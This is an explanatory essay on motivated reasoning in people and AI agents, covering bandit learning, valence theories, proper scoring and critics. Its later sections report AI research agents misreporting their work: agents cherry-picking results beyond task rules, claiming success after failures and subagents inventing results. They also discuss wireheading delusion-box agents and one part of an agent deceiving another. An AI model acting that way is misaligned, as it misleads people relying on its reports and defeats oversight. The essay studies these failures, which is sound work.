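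Claude 1.3 may have picked up these patterns from human writing, but the other agents in the study couldn't have, because they were small neural networks that the researchers trained from scratch on slot-machine tasks, with only reward to learn from. They showed all three patterns and earned more than either Claude 1.3 or people. Schubert and colleagues therefore suggest that the asymmetry is a rational response to these tasks.

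Given Godara's result, the networks may instead have had accurate estimates that became more stable. Schubert and colleagues chose this training method because it tends to produce agents that learn in a nearly Bayes-optimal way, and a Bayes-optimal learner can look biased when researchers fit constant learning rates to its choices. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that another process could explain the fitted rates, but add that experiments with people had not yet supported the alternatives. Researchers could test this by training a second network to decode each machine's estimated success rate from the agent's internal activity, then comparing those estimates with the true rates.

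More recent language models are even less likely to change their choices. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model play a similar game, searching for gold on Planet X or Planet Y. Each model played 200 games of 100 rounds for every combination of settings. When both planets yielded gold 25% of the time and the researchers minimized randomness in the models' answers, Gemini 2.5 and the DeepSeek model switched planets after only 3% of losses and GPT-4.1 after 9%. In at least 90% of its games, each model chose the same planet in at least 80% of rounds. The models almost always started with Planet X, which the instructions mentioned first.

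When one planet gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, the models chose the better one on at least 95% of rounds at the same setting, so their rigidity lost them few rewards. They would lose many more if the better planet changed partway through the game, which Wang and colleagues didn't test.

The study doesn't show that the models learn asymmetrically, though this behavior looks like a failure to learn from losses. Wang and colleagues fitted only one learning rate, and they explain the rigidity as slow learning combined with almost no randomness in the choices. The learning model they fitted also starts every estimate at zero. Once a planet has given a reward, later losses can lower its estimate toward zero but never below it, so a learner that always picks the higher estimate will never try a planet it hasn't visited. Such a learner would stay put even with equal learning rates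 for gains and losses, because its estimate for the unvisited planet is too low rather than its estimate for the familiar one being too high.

A related asymmetry can arise in training language models. Some training methods make successful answers more likely and ignore failures, while others also make failed answers less likely. *e3* (2025) compared the two and found that models trained on both successes and failures tried more distinct approaches to a problem and gained more from extra time to reason. Training changes the probability that the model writes certain text, rather than an estimate of an option's reward, but ignoring failures reduced exploration here too.

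### Which agents should learn this way

The argument that optimism improves choices depends on the choices being noisy. Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz found that when choices followed the estimates exactly, no pair of unequal learning rates did significantly better than the best equal pair. They also acknowledge that an unbiased learner could do as well as a biased one if its choices were less noisy.

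An agent may be able to get the same benefit without any false beliefs. Suppose it has accurate estimates of 10% and 20% for two machines. If it multiplies the difference by 1.8 before making its noisy choice, it will pick the better machine as often as the optimistic learner does. It can still report the accurate figures if someone offers it a bet. This works when the noise enters after the multiplication and the agent can represent the larger difference. The multiplication would amplify any noise in the estimates as much as it amplifies the difference. Biased learning may not help with that kind of noise either, according to Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz.

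A simpler agent that has to use the same stored number to forecast and to choose, and can't reduce the noise, might still earn the most by learning asymmetrically. But the best direction would depend on the task, since an agent that sees only the results of its own choices should be optimistic about poor options and pessimistic about rich ones. The false estimates would also do harm if the agent used them for anything besides choosing between these options. For example, an optimistic learner that believes a machine pays 43% of the time, when it actually pays 20%, would pay 30 cents for each chance to win a dollar and lose 10 cents per play on average.

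When learners also see the results of options they rejected, learning more from results that confirm their choices helps in a wider range of tasks, but the best amount of bias still varies. Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz cite an estimate that people learn about three times as fast from confirming results as from disconfirming ones. In their simulations, a bias this strong often helps when choices are noisy, but it does harm when choices are precise and the environment changes.

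A preference for confirming evidence can also be correct when the evidence is unclear. *Ambiguity and confirmation bias in reward learning* points out that an agent needs its earlier beliefs to interpret an ambiguous result. If someone has had nineteen good meals at a restaurant, and the twentieth tastes odd while they have a cold, they are right to put more of the blame on the cold. Under Bayes' rule, they would be equally right to blame the restaurant if the first nineteen meals had been bad. An agent that reasons this way favors what it already believed, whether or not it wanted to believe it.

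## How reward steers attention and reasoning

An agent that learns equally from good and bad news can still become too hopeful if it avoids looking where it expects bad news, as when someone leaves a bank statement unopened. One account of motivated reasoning, which starts from such cases, holds that brains choose what to look at and think about the same way they choose actions, by learning what has felt good, and that this lets wishes influence beliefs.

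### Seeing a lion and looking for one

In *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that reward trains the parts of the brain that control behavior, but not the parts that work out what is there. Someone who travels to a place full of lions and gets mauled should become less likely to make such plans. But recognizing a lion is also unpleasant. If the visual system learned from reward in the same way, it would learn not to recognize lions, and the person would fail to avoid the next one.

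Some mental activity falls between the two. Suppose someone notices a yellowish blob in the corner of their eye. Turning to look is an action, so reward can train it, and what they see may be unpleasant. Alexander expects most people to turn anyway, but points out that people who think they are behind on their taxes often dread opening their budgeting software, and their finances get worse.

Alexander suggests that thinking about taxes or politics may run on "partly-reinforceable architecture". If reward fully controlled people's beliefs about their taxes, they could train themselves to believe they had paid, and a letter from the tax office would not change their minds. If reward had only 5% control, they could still learn not to check whether they had paid.

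This is speculation about the brain, and seeing and acting may be less separate than the lion example suggests. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2022) asked people to identify visual patterns, some of which could lead to an electric shock or a loss of money. Across four experiments with 1,116 people, participants were less likely to identify a pattern correctly if it could lead to a shock or loss, and the effect was larger for more ambiguous patterns. They may have looked at the patterns differently, or picked the more comforting answer when they weren't sure, so the result doesn't show that reward had retrained their vision.

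### How valence selects the evidence

Steven Byrnes gives a more detailed version in *Valence & Beliefs*. In his account, the brain's world model learns by predicting upcoming sensory input and correcting its mistakes. A separate system learns from reward and gives each thought a valence, a running assessment of the thought as good or bad. The brain tends to keep thoughts with positive valence and drop those with negative valence.

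This division prevents the crudest kind of wishful thinking. People who open an empty wallet believe it is empty, however much they want cash, because their world model learns from what they see. Otherwise, they might keep opening their wallets in the hope of finding money.

But valence also influences where people look and what they pay attention to, and therefore what their world model learns from. Byrnes gives the example of someone who wants to believe that socialists are violent. They can't sincerely believe this just by deciding to, but they can search for news stories about violent socialists, read the top 50, and avoid thinking about how they found them. Their world model then learns from these stories as it would from any others.

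The stories mislead a reader only if the reader avoids thinking about how they were found. Fifty stories found by searching for violence are weak evidence of how violent socialists are in general, and a reader who kept the search in mind would hardly change their estimate. Byrnes's model can explain why people don't keep it in mind. Noticing that one has been reading only one side is unpleasant, and people tend to drop unpleasant thoughts.

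Valence can also select among a person's own ideas. To work out how to open a coconut, someone keeps the ending "and then the coconut will be open" in mind and searches for actions that could lead to it. Because they want the coconut open, this ending adds positive valence to every thought in the search, and they keep going. An engineer looking for flaws in their own widget design has to keep in mind the ending "and then the widget will fail". That ending means embarrassment and extra work, so the engineer is inclined to stop searching at the first excuse.

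Byrnes assumes that the valences of a thought's parts roughly add up. Suppose the idea that the widget will fail has a valence of −4 for the engineer, and the satisfaction of being careful has a valence of +1. The total is −3, so the engineer stops looking for flaws. For a colleague whose job is to find flaws, the idea of failure might have a valence of +3, so they keep looking. Byrnes thinks this is why companies often give the job of attacking a plan to a separate "red team". Even if the two people were equally skilled and judged each flaw in the same way, the colleague would find more flaws.

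Valence could be how wishes influence reasoning in the way Kunda described. It also explains where the late-night Civilization player's arguments come from, which the planning hypothesis does not. The player keeps the appealing idea of another turn in mind and searches for thoughts that fit it, such as the thought that the middle of a turn is a bad place to stop.

### Worry and the wish to fail

Byrnes accepts that worry is an exception to the tendency to drop unpleasant thoughts. He describes a parent whose child has missed curfew and who imagines the child injured, then arrested, then murdered, without wanting any of this to be true. He explains the exception with involuntary attention, which valence doesn't control. A badly itching arm makes it almost impossible to think about anything else, even though thinking about the itch is unpleasant. Anxiety may work in the same way. The parent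 can drop the thought of an injury, but the next thought will also be about the danger.

Byrnes also points out that people sometimes want to fail. A small child who has been told to pick up a bowl may put on a show of being unable to, because failing would prove that the request was unreasonable. Motivated reasoning would then push the child toward pessimism about the task.

Both additions are plausible, but they make the account harder to test. If positive valence explains hopeful beliefs, and anxiety or a hidden wish to fail explains gloomy ones, the account can explain any belief after the fact. A fair test would measure the wish and the anxiety separately and predict the direction of the error in advance. A precise model would help, but most theories of motivated reasoning are only verbal, as Rigoli (2026) notes in *Bayes or Pascal?*, which proposes a computational one.

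### When feelings count as evidence

Byrnes describes a second way for valence to affect beliefs. The world model also receives valence as a sensation, like hunger or pain, and uses it to sort things into categories. For example, someone who likes religion but dislikes Scientology is more likely to say that Scientology isn't really a religion.

Treating a feeling as evidence can be reasonable. A company that makes great mufflers probably makes good tires too, so a good impression of the company helps people guess how good its other products are before trying them. But the same habit can mislead people when their feelings have little bearing on the question.

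In a study published in 2000, Melissa Finucane and colleagues asked people to rate the risks and benefits of technologies such as nuclear power and food preservatives. Participants tended to rate a technology as high in benefit and low in risk, or the reverse, especially when they had little time. The researchers concluded that participants were relying on an overall feeling about each technology. Byrnes suggests that some participants may instead have misread "How beneficial is it?" as "Is it good, all things considered?"

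The psychologists David Melnikoff and Nina Strohminger argued in 2024 that wishful thinking can follow from Bayes' rule. On their account, people who set a goal gain private information in the form of feelings, specifically the affective prediction error, which is the difference between how good something feels and how good they expected it to feel. Two groups with the same prior beliefs and evidence can then reach opposite conclusions because they have opposite goals.

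Suppose a fan thinks there is a 50% chance that their team won a match. They see an unclear clip of the last minute and feel better than they expected to. If they think this feeling comes 60% of the time when their team has won and 40% of the time when it has lost, Bayes' rule raises their estimate to 60%. A fan of the other team who reasons the same way and gets the same feeling from the clip will lower their estimate that the first team won from 50% to 40%.

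Each fan's calculation is correct, but that doesn't make the feeling reliable. If wanting a team to win tends to produce good feelings whether or not the team won, a fan who knew this would give those feelings less weight. Wishes can therefore shift beliefs on average only if people are wrong about where their feelings come from. Molavi makes a similar point about people who are wrong about how often good news arrives.

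Borghi and Shankar (2025), in *A Comment on "Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible"*, checked the analysis of the five experiments that Melnikoff and Strohminger ran to test their theory. They fully reproduced the reported results of the first two after rewriting part of the code. The findings of the first three held when they added back participants who had failed attention checks. They couldn't find the data for the fourth experiment and only partly reproduced the fifth. Because they reused the original data, their work doesn't show whether the findings would hold for new participants.

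### Believing as a step in a plan

The LessWrong post *Backchaining causes wishful thinking* proposes a different link between planning and belief. Backchaining means starting from a goal, finding an action that would achieve it, then finding what would make that action possible, and so on. The post argues that the brain treats believing something as a kind of action. To add an action to a plan, a planner needs to find something that makes it possible, but doesn't need to look for everything that might prevent it. If the brain handles beliefs the same way, it will accept a belief as soon as it finds one thing that supports it.

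This shortcut works well for physical actions because failures are easy to notice. An animal that pokes a stick into a termite mound can pull it out and see whether there are termites on it. But people often get no such feedback after adopting a false belief, so they can build a long argument out of weak steps without noticing. If each of five steps has a 60% chance of being right when the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are right is only about 8%.

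According to the post, a planner working forward from the present wouldn't have this bias, but would face so many possibilities that it probably wouldn't get anything done. However, working backward doesn't by itself cause wishful thinking. Some theorem-proving programs work backward from the statement they are meant to prove to known facts, and they don't prove false statements because every step has to be valid. A planner could similarly multiply the probabilities of its steps and reject an argument with an 8% chance of being right. Its goal would influence which arguments it considered, but not how likely it thought they were. The bias comes from accepting a step too easily, which saves time.

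### What people choose to read

If valence influences what people look at, they should prefer information that supports their views, and this preference should weaken when opposing information would help them get something they want. Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009) combined decades of research on this preference in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*. In a typical study, participants state an opinion or make a decision, then choose what to read from a list of titles, half of which support their position. In an early example, mothers said whether they thought genes or environment mattered more to a child's development, then chose between speeches defending each view. Most chose the speech they agreed with.

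Across 300 groups of participants, people were almost twice as likely to choose information that agreed with their views as information that disagreed (an odds ratio of 1.92, or a difference of 0.36 standard deviations). Albarracín told the Illinois News Bureau that people are willing to seek out opposing views about one time in three. The table shows how the preference varied. Negative numbers mean that people preferred information that disagreed with their views.

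| Situation | Preference for agreeable information (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| The issue involves the person's values | 0.51 |
| The issue doesn't involve their values | 0.24 |
| The person is confident in their view | 0.23 |
| The person has low confidence in their view | 0.45 |
| Agreeable information is more useful for the task | 0.54 |
| Disagreeable information is more useful for the task | −0.39 |

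The reversal in the last row came from tasks such as preparing for a debate, where it helps to know the other side's arguments. This fits Byrnes's model, since the prospect of winning the debate would give those arguments positive valence. But someone who simply wanted useful information would also seek out those arguments.

Hart and colleagues found that confident people had a weaker preference for articles that agreed with them, which suggests that less confident people found opposing articles threatening. If people avoided opposing articles only because they expected them to be wrong, the most confident people should have avoided them most. The evidence is indirect, however, because Hart and colleagues counted people in a good mood or with little anxiety as confident.

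Most of these studies compare information that people agree with to information that they don't, rather than welcome news to unwelcome news. *When freedom of choice leads to bias* comes closer to the second comparison, because its participants were led to think that their health might be at risk. They tended to choose reassuring information, and may have done so even when it conflicted with their own opinion, though the paper presents this conclusion as tentative.

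### Extra scrutiny for unwelcome evidence

People can also treat evidence unequally after they see it. In 1992, the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez told participants they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. According to a passage quoted by Decision Science News, the participants put saliva on a strip of paper and waited to see whether it turned green. Some had been told that green meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they had the deficiency. The strip was ordinary paper that never changed color. People who hoped for green waited much longer before accepting the result.

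In another of their experiments, participants judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with information about the student, most of it damning. They could stop once they had reached a firm conclusion. Those who liked the student turned over more cards than those who didn't.

Waiting for good news can bias a person's beliefs even if they judge each result correctly. Suppose someone has a 50% chance of being healthy and takes a test that is right 80% of the time. If the result is good, they accept it and put their chance of being healthy at 80%. If it is bad, they take the test again and believe only the second result. Over many such people, the average estimated chance of being healthy is about 60%, although only 50% are healthy. If they still retested after a bad result but counted both results, a bad one followed by a good one would cancel out, and the average would be 50%.

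*Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) reports two experiments, with 126 and 136 students, on how people select and scrutinize political arguments. In the selection task, students could read eight of 16 arguments about gun control or affirmative action, and saw only each argument's source before choosing. The third of students who knew the most about politics chose sources on their own side 70% to 75% of the time. In this group, a typical opponent of stricter gun control read six arguments from the National Rifle Association or the Republican Party and two from the other side.

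In a second task, students rated four arguments on each side of an issue while a computer secretly timed them. On average, they spent only one or two seconds longer on arguments they disagreed with. But for students who knew more about politics or had stronger opinions, the difference was four to seven seconds, an increase of 25% to 50%. When asked to list their thoughts, students in the second experiment listed far more, nearly all critical, for arguments they disagreed with. The students did this despite repeated instructions to set their feelings aside and be objective.

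After students rated the balanced set of arguments about affirmative action, the attitudes of the most knowledgeable third also became 27% more extreme on average. The students who had rated the arguments most evenhandedly showed no such change.

Small biases at different stages can add up to a large one. Suppose a reader who is undecided but hopes a claim is true sees headlines for 18 equally strong articles, nine on each side. Each article should change the odds by a factor of 1.2. The reader picks six favorable articles and three unfavorable ones without correcting for the imbalance, which raises their estimate from 50% to 63%. If they also treat each favorable article as worth a factor of 1.3 and each unfavorable one as worth 1.1, their estimate rises to 78%. If they then forget one unfavorable article, it rises to 80%.

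The example assumes that every bias points the same way and that nothing corrects them. In real life, a friend might mention an article the reader skipped, or the reader might remember an argument well because it irritated them. Laboratory studies usually measure one stage at a time, so they don't show how large the combined bias is.

### Whether prior beliefs explain the results

Strong prior beliefs can produce the same stubbornness as wishes. *When Rituals Fail* works this out for people who keep believing in a ritual after it fails. A believer can reason that someone may have performed the ritual badly. Let b be the believer's confidence that the ritual works, and let c be the chance that a working ritual would have succeeded on this occasion. After a failure, their confidence should be

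b(1 − c) / (1 − bc).

If c is 50%, someone who was 95% confident should fall only to 90%, while someone who was 50% confident should fall to 33%. The same formula can justify one of Alexander's examples of motivated reasoning, in which a person blames the failure of a political program on sabotage by the other party. But it also limits how often a person can reasonably use this excuse, since five separate failures should lower their confidence from 95% to 37%.

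Prior beliefs could also explain the experiment with the paper strip. Most people expect to be healthy, so those who had heard that green meant healthy expected the strip to turn green and had good reason to keep waiting when it didn't. The others expected it to stay the same.

The political scientist Andrew Little showed in 2025 that for any motivated reasoner, there is an unmotivated one with different prior beliefs who ends up with the same opinions. Suppose someone starts at 50% and sees evidence that should lower their estimate to 33%, but wishful thinking brings it back up to 50%. An unbiased person who started at 67% would also end at 50% after seeing the same evidence. An experimenter who knows only each person's party and final belief can't tell which of them is biased.

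Taber and Lodge take this objection seriously. They say one could replace the word "bias" with "skepticism" throughout their article, since a carefully formed opinion may deserve more trust than a claim from a political opponent. But they think skepticism becomes bias when it leads people to avoid information. They also find it hard to see how two sides could rationally move further apart after reading the same arguments. But this can happen if each side trusts only its own sources, because each then sees a balanced set as containing good arguments for its own conclusion and worthless ones for the other.

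Another well-known result has failed to replicate. In 2013, Dan Kahan and colleagues gave people a table of numbers that was easy to misread. When the table described a skin cream, people who were good with numbers were more likely to read it correctly. When it described a gun ban, the people best with numbers were also the most divided by politics. This suggested that they used their skill mainly to avoid answers they didn't like. Kahan's team called this motivated numeracy. Larger studies later failed to find that skill with numbers increases political bias. This also casts some doubt on Taber and Lodge's finding that the most knowledgeable students were the most biased, although they measured political knowledge instead of skill with numbers. But people could still engage in motivated reasoning even if ability doesn't make it worse.

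The best way to answer the prior-beliefs objection is to change what people want while keeping their beliefs the same. In 2002, Erica Dawson, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan asked people to test a rule by choosing which cards to turn over, a task that most people get wrong because they don't look for counterexamples. About half chose correctly when the rule implied that they might die early, compared with roughly 15% when it wasn't threatening. The researchers invented the threat, so the two groups probably didn't differ in their general beliefs. But people may find their own early death implausible as well as unwelcome, which would also be a reason to check the rule more carefully.

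In a 2026 experiment, Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski avoided most of this problem by randomly assigning people to a country's team and telling them their personality matched its national character. Even this weak attachment produced a small bias in how they judged information. Celniker and Ditto also found that wishes and prior beliefs separately predict how people judge a study. Together, these findings suggest that wishes have some effect of their own, though it may be much smaller than the differences between political partisans, who also have different prior beliefs.

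### When reward favors accuracy

If people learn from reward which thoughts to pursue, they can also learn to pursue unpleasant ones. Byrnes points out that most people don't fool themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because they get wet if they are wrong. Someone who is wrong about politics usually suffers no direct consequence, so they have little opportunity to learn better habits.

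High stakes don't seem to be enough to prevent motivated reasoning. Hart and colleagues found that people preferred agreeable information at least as strongly when the issue could affect their own lives, for example through their career or their risk of cancer from smoking. This doesn't contradict Byrnes's explanation, because someone who avoids reading about cancer feels better immediately and any harm may come decades later, whereas someone deciding whether to take an umbrella gets feedback the same day.

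Byrnes recommends making it less unpleasant to be wrong and more rewarding to look for mistakes. If the engineer works at a company that praises people for finding their own errors, the valences of −4 for failure and +1 for being careful might change to −2 and +3, and the engineer would keep searching. The engineer would still want the widget to work, but the company would have to reward the search itself, including searches that find nothing.

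Byrnes expects a capable AI to have some motivated reasoning too, but to learn similar habits to correct it. The account applies only to agents that learn from reward what to look at or think about. Having a program read every article on a fixed list keeps it from learning to skip unwelcome articles, but also useless ones.

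## Whether an agent can keep its predictions apart from its goals

An engineer could try to prevent motivated reasoning by assigning forecasting to a separate part of the agent and scoring that part only on accuracy. Skewing the forecasts would then not improve its score. But the agent's goals can still affect which data that part receives.

### A predictor scored only on accuracy

Suppose a forecasting program earns the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever actually happened. If it believes the chance of rain is p and reports q, its expected score is

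p · log(q) + (1 − p) · log(1 − q).

The expected logarithmic score is highest when the reported probability q equals the estimated probability p. A program that estimates a 60% chance of rain and reports 60% has an expected score of −0.673, using natural logarithms. If it reports 80% because its owner's garden needs rain, it scores better on wet days but much worse on dry ones, and its expected score falls to −0.778.

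Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if honest reporting maximizes the average score, and some sensible-looking rules are not proper. Suppose a program believes an event has a 60% chance of happening, and its score is the probability it gave to the actual outcome. By its own estimate, it would score 0.52 on average if it reported 60% and 0.60 if it reported 100%, so it would do best by exaggerating.

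A weather predictor judged by the logarithmic score still makes mistakes when it has little data or computing power, but the score doesn't bias those mistakes toward what the rest of the agent wants. This assumes that the predictor can't influence the weather or choose which days are scored.

### How goals get in through the data

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new fertilizer works. A field trial comes out positive 70% of the time if the fertilizer works and 30% of the time if it doesn't. An agent that wants the fertilizer to work runs three trials and passes one result to its predictor, choosing a positive one if there is one.

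A predictor that assumes there was only one trial will raise its estimate to 70% after a positive result. But three trials produce at least one positive result 97% of the time if the fertilizer works and 66% of the time if it doesn't, so the correct estimate is only 60%. A negative result means that all three trials were negative, and the estimate should fall to 7%. The estimates of a predictor that accounts for this selection average 50%, so they aren't biased, while those of a predictor that doesn't account for it average 63%.

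The predictor doesn't have to know how many trials there were. If it is unsure whether the agent ran one or three, its estimates will still be right on average as long as it gives each possibility the right probability. A proper score may not reveal the mistake, though, because a predictor scored only on the results it receives could do well by learning that about 82% of them are positive, without learning whether the fertilizer works.

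Goals can also guide an agent's research without biasing its predictions. If the agent uses what it already knows to choose the next trial, and the predictor sees every result, the predictor can update as usual without correcting for how the trials were chosen. The bias arises when the agent drops results after seeing them and the predictor doesn't allow for this.

An agent with unlimited memory and computation could remember everything it saw and work out the effect of every choice. A bounded agent has to discard most of what it sees, and often can't remember why. If it discards unwelcome results and forgets that it did so, its estimates become too optimistic, whereas discarding results at random would only make them less precise.

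### Byrnes's dilemma

Steven Byrnes argues in *Valence & Beliefs* that there is no practical way to build a highly capable AI whose desires don't affect its beliefs. If an AI can use its full intelligence and motivation to direct its own thinking, including choosing what to learn from, its desires will affect its beliefs to some extent. Byrnes doubts that an AI without this ability will ever do innovative science as well as people do, and he thinks GPT-4 is an AI of this kind.

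The first half of the argument is correct, since such an AI's desires will affect what it knows. A geologist looking for copper learns more about copper than about tin. But this leads the geologist to overestimate how much copper there is only if they also lose track of how they selected the evidence. Every bounded agent sometimes does, so Byrnes is probably right that any agent that directs its own thinking is susceptible to motivated reasoning. The effect could still be any size, from 13 percentage points, as with the fertilizer, to a small fraction of one.

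By 2026, AI agents were doing original research. Unlike GPT-4 as Byrnes describes it, these agents choose which experiments to run, read the results and decide what to try next. This puts them at least partly in the first group, even if the underlying network stays fixed during a project, so their research does not necessarily refute the second half.

The dilemma also leaves out designs in which goals guide the search but a fixed test determines what the agent accepts. An agent may search only for proofs of a theorem it wants to be true, but a reliable proof checker will still reject a faulty proof. This protects the agent only on questions that have such a test.

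### What research agents do with a preferred answer

Data analysis usually has no such test, because researchers can defend many ways of analyzing the same data. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents opposing beliefs about four questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They assigned each belief to 20 agents running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and told all of them to analyze the data rigorously. Each agent tried ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, could see all its earlier results, and then chose one of the 100 models to report.

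In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly the same results. The gap between their results grew as they chose what to try next, and grew again when they chose what to report. On immigration, it reached 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing views who had analyzed the same data. Shuffling the data to remove any real link between immigration and attitudes still left a gap about 40% as large as the agents' original one.

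The agents' notes show how this happened. Two agents found nearly the same negative association between immigration and support for welfare. The one with anti-immigration beliefs treated it as a consistent finding, while the one with pro-immigration beliefs suspected that it reflected other differences between countries and adjusted for them. Either response could be reasonable, so an agent can reach a biased conclusion without making a calculation error.

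The experiment shows how much a preference can change a conclusion through the choice of analyses alone. It doesn't show that the agents wanted anything, because Miao and colleagues assigned them beliefs rather than wishes, and the agents may have been role-playing.

Agents can also select results when they haven't been assigned an opinion. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a case study in which agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. Removing the selection that went beyond the task's rules eliminated most of the improvement they reported. The transcripts show that the agents knew they were doing this, so it looks more like misleading reporting than motivated reasoning.

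The agents in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) come closer to losing track of the evidence. They repeatedly reported success after clear failures. The paper says this happened partly because the agents relied on their own summaries, written during the experiments, instead of the raw logs. A summary that leaves out the failures affects a later reader in the same way as the missing fertilizer trials.

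*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found the opposite tendency in two case studies. The agents started with more appealing claims, then dropped them in favor of negative results. Seven of 11 people had expected the agent to cherry-pick its results or keep trying analyses until one looked significant. Some collaborators complained that the agents had settled on a negative result too early, which is also a way to avoid further work.

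These results fit Byrnes's expectation that a sufficiently smart AI would recognize that accurate beliefs are useful and learn habits that correct most of the damage. Dropping a weak but attractive claim is one such habit, though two case studies can't show how common it is.

### When one part of an agent can fool another

In *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper about agents that are part of the world they reason about, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski imagine an agent with two parts. The epistemic part aims only for accurate beliefs, and the instrumental part uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. An instrumental part that becomes much more capable than the epistemic part may deceive it.

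They call this a "straw agent design" and say that treating the parts as separate agents with their own goals isn't very realistic. But they think the underlying problem is hard to avoid, because it is difficult to ask one part of a system to do something without also rewarding it for convincing the other parts that it has done it. They therefore recommend designs that don't rely on the parts being similarly powerful. A predictor that can check 100 arguments a day would offer little protection against a planner that can generate 10,000 and submit the most persuasive ones.

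Making accuracy the goal of the whole agent would remove this conflict but create another problem. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its inputs before they reach it. The paper considers four idealized agents with unlimited computing power.

| Agent | What it tries to maximize | Does it use the box? |
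|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward signal in its input | Yes, to set the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Early achievement of a goal defined by its observations | Yes, to produce the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of inputs it predicts correctly | Yes, to make its inputs predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | Not consistently, because the box hides the world |

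The reinforcement-learning agent uses the box once it thinks the probability that the box exists is higher than 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward it expects without the box. If r is 0.5, the threshold is about 67%. This agent can still observe the rest of the world while using the box, because it only has to change its reward. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see the world.

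None of these agents needs to hold a false belief. The prediction-seeking agent could fill its input with zeros, correctly predict more zeros, and know that it is using the box. This is closer to avoiding information than to excessive optimism. But the example shows that scoring a predictor on accuracy works only if the predictor can't choose easy inputs. If another part of the agent chooses the inputs, that part's goals determine what the predictor learns.

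The knowledge-seeking agent avoids both problems. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, designed it to explore its entire world in the best possible way and proved that, under certain conditions, it eventually does. But an agent whose only goal is to learn has no reason to do anything else its designers might need.

An agent with other goals can avoid the delusion box if it cares about the world instead of its inputs. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard recommends defining the agent's goals in terms of its model of the world. *Embedded Agency* describes a similar agent that judges each plan by its current standard of success. A plan to rig that standard would score badly, because the current standard gives no credit for rigged scores. Hibbard points out that his design needs an accurate model, since someone who mistakes a pistol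 for a hair dryer may shoot themselves trying to dry their hair. This gives the agent a reason to want accurate beliefs, but it doesn't give a bounded agent the means to keep track of all its evidence.

### World models that predict only what matters

An agent's goals can also influence which parts of the world it represents. MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, plans with a world model that it learns from experience. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes how MuZero's developers trained the model to predict the reward, the value of a position (how much reward should follow), and the move the program's search would choose. The model does not have to predict what the next screen or board will look like.

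This approach follows the principle of value equivalence, under which a model is good enough if it gives the right values for the policies and value estimates the agent cares about. A delivery robot's model of its route could then leave out the color of the walls. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) shows that, under a mild assumption, training a model with a version of MuZero's method also makes it more value-equivalent for the policy the agent is following. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such models as giving correct values even when they predict observations incorrectly.

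Leaving the color of the walls out of a robot's model isn't wishful thinking, and it saves memory and computation that a small machine may need for other things. But if the robot's task later changes to delivering parcels to the red door, the model won't help it find the door.

In practice, MuZero's model isn't fully accurate about value either. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained agents on two simple control tasks and the Atari game Breakout. The models predicted rewards well over a few steps, but the errors grew over longer sequences and were larger for actions the agent rarely took. In the two control tasks, models from early in training were also bad at evaluating the better policies the agents learned later.

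This limits what the agent can discover by planning. MuZero's search failed completely in Breakout and one of the control tasks when it ran without the learned preferences that normally guide it toward familiar moves. Those preferences keep the search in areas where the model is more accurate, but they also make it harder for the agent to find out that an unfamiliar strategy is better.

He, Moerland and colleagues measured the size of the errors in MuZero's model, not their direction, so their results don't show that MuZero is too optimistic. But an agent that uses such a model to search for the action with the highest predicted value will tend to choose actions whose value it overestimates, an effect called the optimizer's curse. Training the model to predict every observation might make it more accurate for unfamiliar actions, but would use some of its capacity on details that don't matter.

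### What separate critics can catch

A critic that doesn't share the agent's goals can look for what the agent has missed. How much it helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 language models as solvers of problems and as verifiers of solutions. They measured the gain from a verifier as

share of accepted solutions that are correct − share of all solutions that are correct.

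Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time. A verifier that accepts 90% of its correct solutions and 30% of its wrong ones raises accuracy among the accepted solutions to 82%. If the verifier accepts 90% of the wrong solutions too, accuracy stays at 60%.

Models gained least from checking their own solutions and most from having a model of a different family check them. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more likely one was to accept the other's mistakes. In the two families where researchers could make the comparison, training a model to reason better made it more likely to accept its own wrong answers, but also better at checking other families' answers. Some of the strongest models may also have gained little from a second check because they had already checked their work while solving the problem. One family checked its work this way in 96% of its answers.

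These models had no stated preference for any answer, so the study mostly measures shared blind spots. Verifiers helped more with mathematics and logic than with factual questions. Checking a completed Sudoku grid is much easier than filling it in, but checking an obscure fact takes the same knowledge as answering the question.

A critic also needs access to the right evidence. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the agent in charge, which was told to double-check their work, caught all five. But in the study by Miao and colleagues, an AI reviewer found no major errors in 86% of the agents' analyses, even though agents with opposing beliefs had reached different conclusions. Human experts judged a sample of 40 analyses, and 78% of these were approved by most of the experts who judged them. The reviewers saw only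 a summary of the analysis each agent had chosen to report, so they couldn't tell what the agent had left out.

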